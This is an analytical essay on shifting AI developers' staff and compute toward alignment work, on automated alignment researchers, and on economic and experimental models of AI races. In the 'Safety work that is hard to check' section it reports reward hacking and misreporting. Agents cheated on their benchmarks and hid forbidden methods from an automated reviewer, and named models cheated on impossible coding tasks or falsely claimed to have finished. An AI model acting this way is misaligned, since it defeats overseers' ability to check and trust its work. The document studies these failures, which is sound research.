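Unlike chips, reassigned staff need time to learn the new work. No developer appears to have published how long this takes. Suppose 60 capability researchers move for 13 weeks, each needs four weeks to become useful, and each takes up two weeks of an experienced colleague's time. The safety teams gain 420 weeks of useful work from 780 weeks of staff time, or 54%. If the same people stay for a year, the figure rises to 88%. A short redeployment sacrifices little progress, but it loses a larger share of staff time to training.

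Even so, alignment teams probably have enough work for newcomers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They give this as a reason to automate the research, but it would equally be a reason to move people into it.

### Automated alignment researchers

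If agents can do alignment research, a developer could move chips to safety work and leave most of its staff where they are. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a fairly thorough test at Anthropic of whether agents can do this research.

The experiment covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it in a small open-weight model. Each agent read existing research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It could then look at what the other agents had tried and start again.

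To guard against false success, the researchers didn't let agents train the model to copy a stronger one, and they counted a method as a failure if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also used a benchmark the agents never saw to check whether the fix worked outside the tests the agents had practised on.

The agents' leading method improved scores on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

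The contest was uneven because the human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It is better evidence about cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than one researcher costs for a working day. That figure excludes the cost of the training chips and of building the benchmarks.

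The team also tested more directly whether agents need experts to direct them. They gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Experienced alignment researchers may therefore add little to this kind of work once the benchmarks exist.

In a test closer to a developer's real problem, the team also gave Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

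These results suggest that safety work can use computing power in place of people when a benchmark already measures the problem. When Chen and colleagues first described the study on Anthropic's blog, the title said that automated researchers "can reliably mitigate alignment failures". The later title, which limits the claim to well-characterised failures, is more accurate, because an agent can't find a fix by repeated testing if nobody has noticed the danger.

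Harder failures may also take much longer to test. Some might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt would need a run that long instead of half an hour on one chip. Safety work on these failures could use a lot of computing power and still advance more slowly than capability research, where feedback is usually quicker.

### Safety work that is hard to check

Somebody also has to check what the agents produce. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in a few they tried to hide a forbidden method from the automated reviewer. None of these became a reported result, though an agent trying harder to avoid detection might have succeeded.

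*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that honest mistakes could be a serious problem too. A developer can measure whether a model has become better at mathematics, but can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to judge safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Their judgements can be wrong in consistent ways, and agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers miss.

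In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment that experiment might be the release of a dangerous model. There are already signs that agents behave worse on very hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished.

This limits how much safety a developer can gain from chips alone. If agents produce ten times as much alignment research and the same few people review it, those people must either check each result less carefully or leave most of the research unused. Reassigned capability researchers could help with the reviewing because they know how training experiments go wrong, but they would need enough alignment experience to recognise a convincing mistake. It would be misleading for a developer to count the agents' unchecked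 output as extra safety.

### Taking resources from customers or from research

A developer can take computing power for safety from serving customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, 45% of computing power initially goes to serving customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety.

If the developer takes the computing power from customers, they get less service during the takeoff period, but every new capability arrives on time. If the developer takes it from capability research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the chips the developer will free up when it finishes that research.

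Slowing capability research has a safety benefit of its own, because it gives researchers more time to learn before models reach each dangerous level of capability. But it also means spending more months with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure, so taking a percentage point of computing power from research reduces danger by 25% more than taking it from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking it from customers would reduce danger more.

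However, taking the point from capability research can reduce service to customers much more than taking it directly from them. The loss is 68% greater if customers could use all the chips that capability research eventually frees, but 6% smaller if they could use none. The two losses are equal if customers would receive 63.5% of all computing power after the takeoff period. By Gan's calculation, it is better to take the point from customers above that share and from capability research below it.

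Gan then asks how much a developer could reduce the risk of catastrophe by giving up 11.5% of the service its customers would have received during the takeoff period. If safety gets a constant 14.8% of computing power, with all of the increase taken from customers, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer does more of the safety work early, it falls to 51%. In a milder scenario that starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

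The early version starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Safety gets extra resources for about 15 of the 18 months because the first half of the scale takes that long. Cutting capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point. But with six times the budget, that cut would lower the probability by another 9 to 16 points, because customers would have so little computing power left that taking more from them would be very costly.

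These probabilities follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, so they don't show that customer-funded safety would prevent a third of catastrophes. The break-even point is also sensitive to assumptions about how quickly customers stop valuing extra service, and can drop to 43% or rise above 100%.

Anthropic's accounts may support taking from capability research. Its prospectus implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan compares that 73% with a second threshold, a research share of 64%, above which it is cheaper to take from capability research even if customers could use every freed chip. But the 73% includes free users and internal work, so Anthropic's true research share could be above or below 64%.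 The same calculation for 2025 gives at least 62%.

Moving product engineers to safety work, as Anthropic did in the spring, is roughly like taking computing power from customers, and moving pretraining researchers is closer to taking it from research. The comparison isn't exact, because customers can keep all their computing power while the engineers are away. Chips are also easier to reassign than people, since a chip that has been serving customers can run an alignment experiment the next day.

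A developer could therefore move product engineers to security and give some of the computing power that serves its customers to its existing alignment researchers and their AI agents. This might do a good deal to reduce measurable failures without slowing the next model. The developer would still need more people who understand how frontier models behave in training for safety work that is hard to check, and most of those it could reassign are doing capability research.

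## How rivals respond when one developer slows

The delays in the last section are relative to the developer's own full-speed schedule. How far it falls behind its rivals also depends on whether they slow down too, hold their pace or speed up.

In economic models of AI races, how rivals respond depends largely on whether developers can watch each other and change their plans. In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep it, and they mostly race. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react at any moment, and under some conditions they slow down together without a law or contract requiring it.

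### What a delay does to the odds of winning

Gan's model of the takeoff period, which supplied the delays in the last section, includes a contest for commercial leadership. Suppose three developers get through the period in *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ months. Developer 1 then wins with probability

p₁ = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

The number κ describes how much arriving early matters, and Gan sets it at 0.075 per month. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. Only the differences between arrival dates matter, so if all three developers arrived a month earlier, their chances would stay the same.

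If three developers are evenly matched, each has a 33% chance of finishing first. If one cuts its research share from 50% to 40%, it finishes 1.3 months late and its chance falls to about 31%. If it cuts the share to 25%, it finishes 4.1 months late and its chance falls to about 27%. A developer a full year behind still has a 17% chance.

Every developer keeps a base value of 1 unit if no catastrophe happens, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3 units. A developer level with its rivals has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it can expect 1 + 3 × ⅓, or 2 units. With a 27% chance, it can expect about 1.8 units, a tenth less. It loses about 3% from the 1.3-month delay.

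Gan sets κ by assuming that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then working out how much arriving early must matter for that to be a sensible choice, rather than by using market data. This method can't separate the importance of speed from the size of the prize. If the prize were only as large as the base value, κ would have to be 0.15, and halving the research share would cut the chance of winning to 21%. The loss in expected value would still be about 9%, so it depends less on the assumed size of the prize than the chance of winning does.

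### Why a developer demands so much safety for a month's delay

To compare a delay's drawbacks with its safety benefit, Gan adds up the monthly danger of catastrophe over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so the main scenario's 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

Finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25% to a developer because it gets its money earlier, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win. A developer will therefore delay by a month only if the delay improves its own prospects of survival by at least 2.75%.

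However, the developer's models cause only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a month's delay by all three developers would remove. It accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In Gan's units, that is a cut of 0.083 from the total of 1.39, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

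Under a common rule, all three developers delay together, so nobody's odds change and the 2.5% no longer applies. The full reduction in hazard also counts. The only remaining loss is the 0.25% from getting the money later, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25%.

Because of this difference, a common rule that maximised the developers' joint profits would cut the research share to 0.06% and stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If the rule could delay everyone by no more than a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the probability would fall only to 47%.

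The contest for the prize accounts for much of the racing. If speed did not affect who won, each developer would choose a research share of only 0.33%, even without a rule. But the contest's effect is hard to separate from the effect of each developer ignoring the harm its speed does to the others. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if developers still ignore that harm, and 39% if they already count it.

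### When one of three developers nearly stops

Gan then holds one developer at a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response. All three start with a research share of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%.

| Research share of the developer that slows | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three slowed this much | Share of the joint reduction achieved alone |
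|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When one developer nearly stops its capability research, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule at the same share would achieve. Most of the fall comes from the developer's own restraint, since the probability would still have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%.

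When one developer slows down, two opposing effects determine whether its rivals slow down at all. Each rival is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But the race between the remaining developers is also closer, so an extra month's lead improves their chances more.

For a small slowdown, the first effect is stronger if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the base value, where N is the number of developers. With two developers, that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows a little. The prize has to be more than three times the base value with three developers, eight times with four, and 15 times with five. Below these levels, rivals speed up.

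In Gan's model, the prize is worth exactly three times the base value, so the two effects cancel and rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. Safety redeployments have so far been much closer to a small slowdown than to a near-stop. Under this model, a developer that moves a tenth of its researchers to safety should expect its rivals to keep the same pace, though they would speed up a little if the prize were slightly smaller.

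### More safety work can mean faster racing

Rivals may also put more into research as models become safer, because a month's delay then prevents less harm. If every developer in Gan's model raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 10%, the research share rises from 50% to 59% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 67.5%. With a safety share of 25%, developers put all their remaining computing power into research, and the probability is still 54%. A common rule on research shares would lower that probability to 4% at the same level of safety work.

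Gan estimates the size of this offset by supposing that safety research becomes more productive. If it became 25% more productive and developers kept their pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers speed up in response, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across several such cases, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, which is a substantial loss but leaves most of the gain intact.

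The same reasoning applies to the White House accord, which asks for audits and controls but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from finishing early. Its audits can still reduce risk if they lead developers to do more or better safety work. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still wouldn't limit how fast developers go.

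In the model without a speed limit, sharing capability research would slow the race. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real developers are unlikely to share everything immediately, and any delay or secrecy would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings, a problem Gan doesn't address.

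### How much depends on the assumed danger

Gan also runs the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. In this case, a racing developer accepts a month's delay if it cuts the hazard by at least 1.7%. That threshold is about seven times the one under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the previous case. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the previous case.

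Gan gives no figure for one developer slowing alone in this case. If one developer nearly stopped while its two rivals held their pace, the probability would fall from 25% to about 18.5%, about three tenths of the reduction a common rule achieves. One developer's restraint would therefore reduce the probability by much less here in absolute terms, but by about the same share of what joint action achieves.

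The loss from falling behind changes much more. Developers who spend half their computing power on research while facing a smaller danger must have less to gain from speed, so the fitted κ falls to about 0.01. A 4.1-month delay then reduces the chance of winning only from 33% to 32.5%. The fall to 27% in the main scenario partly reflects Gan's assumption that developers race despite a 75% risk of catastrophe, so it shouldn't be treated as a forecast of what a real company would lose.

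If the danger is below about 12%, no value of κ makes a 50% research share the developers' best choice, because impatience and disregard for the harm to others are enough to push them above that share. Gan notes that median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. A developer that accepts those estimates would race in the model even if speed did not improve its chances of winning.

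The model also leaves out some of what matters most for redeployment. Each developer keeps one research share for the whole period, so it can't move staff for three months and then catch up, and its rivals can't wait to see what happens. Serving customers brings in no revenue in the contest, so a developer gets no commercial benefit from safer products. That benefit is Zuckerberg's main reason for thinking that one company can act alone.

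### More developers, more speed

In Gan's main scenario, two developers would each put 11% of their computing power into capability research. With three developers, each would put in 50%, and with four, 95%, the most the model allows. The percentage rises because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from, and its restraint removes a smaller part of the total danger.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of building artificial general intelligence first. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it towards speed, which raises the risk of disaster when one of them succeeds.

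They also find a critical number of firms. Building the technology has a positive expected value for a firm below that number, but above it, firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation, commitment devices and the entry of a cautious public developer among the policies that can help in some circumstances. Consolidation would conflict with the aims of antitrust law and could leave one company with a great deal of power, so a lower modelled risk of disaster isn't enough to justify a merger.

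### When rivals can watch and react

Fudenberg and Koh model the capabilities of two firms and a safety threshold that represents progress in alignment research and in society's preparations. Each firm can advance at any speed from zero to one and can change speed at any time. The threshold advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

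In the simplest version, the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold. Let λ be its monthly rate. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed, and its rival's advance at full speed reduces them at rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but the danger disappears. Joint pacing therefore pays at least as much as joint racing when

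λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 6% and lowers its rival's by 2%, while safety advances half as fast as capabilities could. If both firms pace themselves, slowing capabilities to match safety, each gives up 2 percentage points of monthly profit growth, so pacing is worthwhile if it avoids a danger of at least 2% a month. With a danger of 2.5% and a discount rate of 5% a month, each firm is worth about 33 times its current monthly profits if both pace, and about 29 times if both race.

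Whether a firm would keep pacing once the two had started is a separate question. Against a rival that always races, a firm that slows gives up its own growth of (1 − g)α and gets nothing back, because the rival's progress goes on reducing its profits. In the example, that costs it 3% a month. The equilibria therefore depend on two cutoffs:

| Danger when above the threshold | Example | What is stable |
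|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Under 2% a month | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 3% a month | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Over 3% a month | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The lower cutoff matches the payoff condition because a firm can always guarantee itself at least the joint racing payoff by racing, so it won't accept a pacing arrangement worth less. The upper cutoff differs from that condition. At a danger of 2.5%, both firms would be better off pacing, but each would still race if it expected the other to race forever.

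### What the follower does first

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, and both firms keep to the safety threshold only after the rival has caught up. A rival that never meant to slow down would behave the same way at first, so the leader can't tell which kind of rival it has by watching the gap close.

In one example, a leader already at the threshold slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That is a small loss for finding out what a rival will do, though the figure comes from one set of invented numbers.

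The leader also has to start close enough to the threshold. If safety is far behind, a firm that pauses long enough for it to catch up gives up too much growth and remains exposed to danger throughout the wait. The leader then races even under the strategy meant to support pacing, which is a reason to slow down before the gap becomes large.

Real rivals' behaviour in 2026 fits more than one explanation. No developer is known to have paused in response to OpenAI's September pause, as Gan's model predicts for a modest slowdown. But a follower would also keep building early in a pacing arrangement, and the 11-day pause gave rivals little time to catch up.

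### Redeployment as faster safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh don't model staff moves, but moving staff to safety can be interpreted as raising *g*, the speed at which the safety threshold advances. If extra safety staff raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, firms that pace can grow faster without danger, so the lower cutoff falls from 2% to 1.6% and the upper one from 3% to 2.4%. At a danger of 2.5%, permanent racing was stable before the change but isn't afterwards.

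On this interpretation, redeployment could make rivals more willing to slow down, but only if its results reach them. The model uses one threshold for both firms. If a developer moves 100 researchers to safety and keeps their methods secret, it mostly makes its own AI systems safer, and its rival has no new reason to slow down. Publishing the methods would fit the model more closely, although the rival could then use them without moving any of its own researchers.

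Even fast safety progress might not stop the racing. If danger is zero at the threshold and rises steadily above it, racing can remain stable however close *g* gets to one, because firms slightly above the threshold face little danger and each has only a weak reason to hold back.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, firms see each other's progress immediately, but real developers use AI systems internally for months before releasing them. To account for this, they add a lag between building a system and deploying it. Rivals see a new system only when it is deployed, so a firm that cheats on a pacing arrangement can race throughout the lag before anyone notices. By then it has a lead that its rival may never close.

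With *g* still at 0.5 and the danger at 2.1% a month, just above the lower cutoff, pacing breaks down if firms can hide their progress for more than about three and a half months. At 2.5% a month, pacing holds even if they can hide it for up to 21 months. Above the upper cutoff, it holds however long they can hide it, because a firm doesn't benefit from racing ahead of a rival that paces, even if the rival never retaliates.

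Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on progress inside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as an example. A developer has a selfish reason to let evaluators in, because its openness removes its rival's fear that it has a hidden lead. But METR's current work at Anthropic wouldn't shorten the lag unless rivals could tell from its reports how fast Anthropic was moving.

### Where the economic models disagree

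Gan's conclusion conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's less than it seems to. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, but developers in that model can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can respond by racing. Both conclusions could be correct, Gan's for an industry in which companies can't see what the others are doing and Fudenberg and Koh's for one in which they can.

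The two models do differ on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, each developer adds to it, so any developer that slows down makes everyone somewhat safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it comes only from the most capable firm, so a leader that slows down can remove all the danger until its rival catches up, while a follower that slows down removes none. The two assumptions differ on whether several AI systems of similar strength are more dangerous than one. The answer may vary with the kind of accident, since a system that escapes from a follower's laboratory can still do plenty of harm.

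The two models also differ on how better safety affects the race. In Gan's model, developers use part of the improvement to go faster, because delay now prevents less harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms become more willing to pace themselves, because they now give up less growth by staying safe. This second result depends on a known threshold below which there is no danger. Nobody can identify such a threshold for today's AI systems, so developers that move staff to safety should probably expect faster development to offset some of the benefit, as in Gan's model.

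The value of second place matters even more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing, because the winner gains decisive military and economic power. Under that assumption, a larger shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, and neither do smaller disasters along the way. The paper proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause and sharing the winner's prize. In Gan's model, the two losers together keep a third of the industry's value, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that is behind keeps earning. Sales figures from 2026 look much more like these two models, but they can't rule out a decisive advantage once AI does most AI research.

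### People in a simulated race

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer than any of these models to showing how people actually respond to a rival's caution. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

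Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that players would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players did choose unsafe development more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

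The results about rivals come from a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. The link with a rival's last move was clearer. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

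The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, it appears when both players chose safe development in the previous round, and it is barely statistically significant. It is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more unsafe play. The effect of the rival's last move also shrinks in an analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others from the start, and it narrowly misses significance there.

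The experiment therefore offers tentative evidence that people respond to a rival's caution by being cautious themselves. Both players' choices depended on everything that had happened before, so nobody can be sure that one move caused the next. Researchers could test for a causal effect by pairing players with a scripted rival that switches to safe development at a random moment.

A developer that falls behind can still be harmed by a catastrophe the winner causes. In the experiment, losing protected a player, because a setback could hit only someone who won or tied. If both players choose unsafe development throughout a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, they tie, and each can expect about 7 points. A player who instead plays safe once, at the start, loses narrowly but keeps 16.6 points for certain. Company boards also decide more slowly than individuals playing a short game, and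 they answer to investors.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The two researchers behind the human experiment also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent replication.

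The models differed in how they responded to rivals. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of humans and Claude Sonnet 5. The best predictor was the gap in the race for GPT-5-nano and the assigned level of risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When its instructions described a more risk-tolerant executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe development 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

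It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but identified the current state of the race only 37% of the time. A model that fails to identify who is ahead can't be responding sensibly to falling behind, even if its choices happen to resemble a human's.

These results are very weak evidence of how AI companies would respond to a rival that moved its staff to safety. They are more useful as a warning about simulating such a race with language models, since the outcome would depend heavily on which model played the rivals and how the instructions described them.
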